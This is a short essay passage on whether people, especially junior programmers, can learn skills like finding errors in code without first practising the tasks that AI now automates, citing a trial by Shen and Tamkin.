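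It is harder to know whether people can learn the skills they still need without first learning the ones that have been automated. Children who never do sums on paper might not develop a feeling for the size of numbers. Programmers who never write code might not learn to find errors in it, since the people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who learned most about finding errors had made and fixed their own. Yet the two people with the highest average score had let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Two people are far too few to tell whether this works for most, but if it does, juniors could learn to review code without spending years writing it. A firm that stops teaching juniors to write code may not find out whether they can review it until it needs them to.
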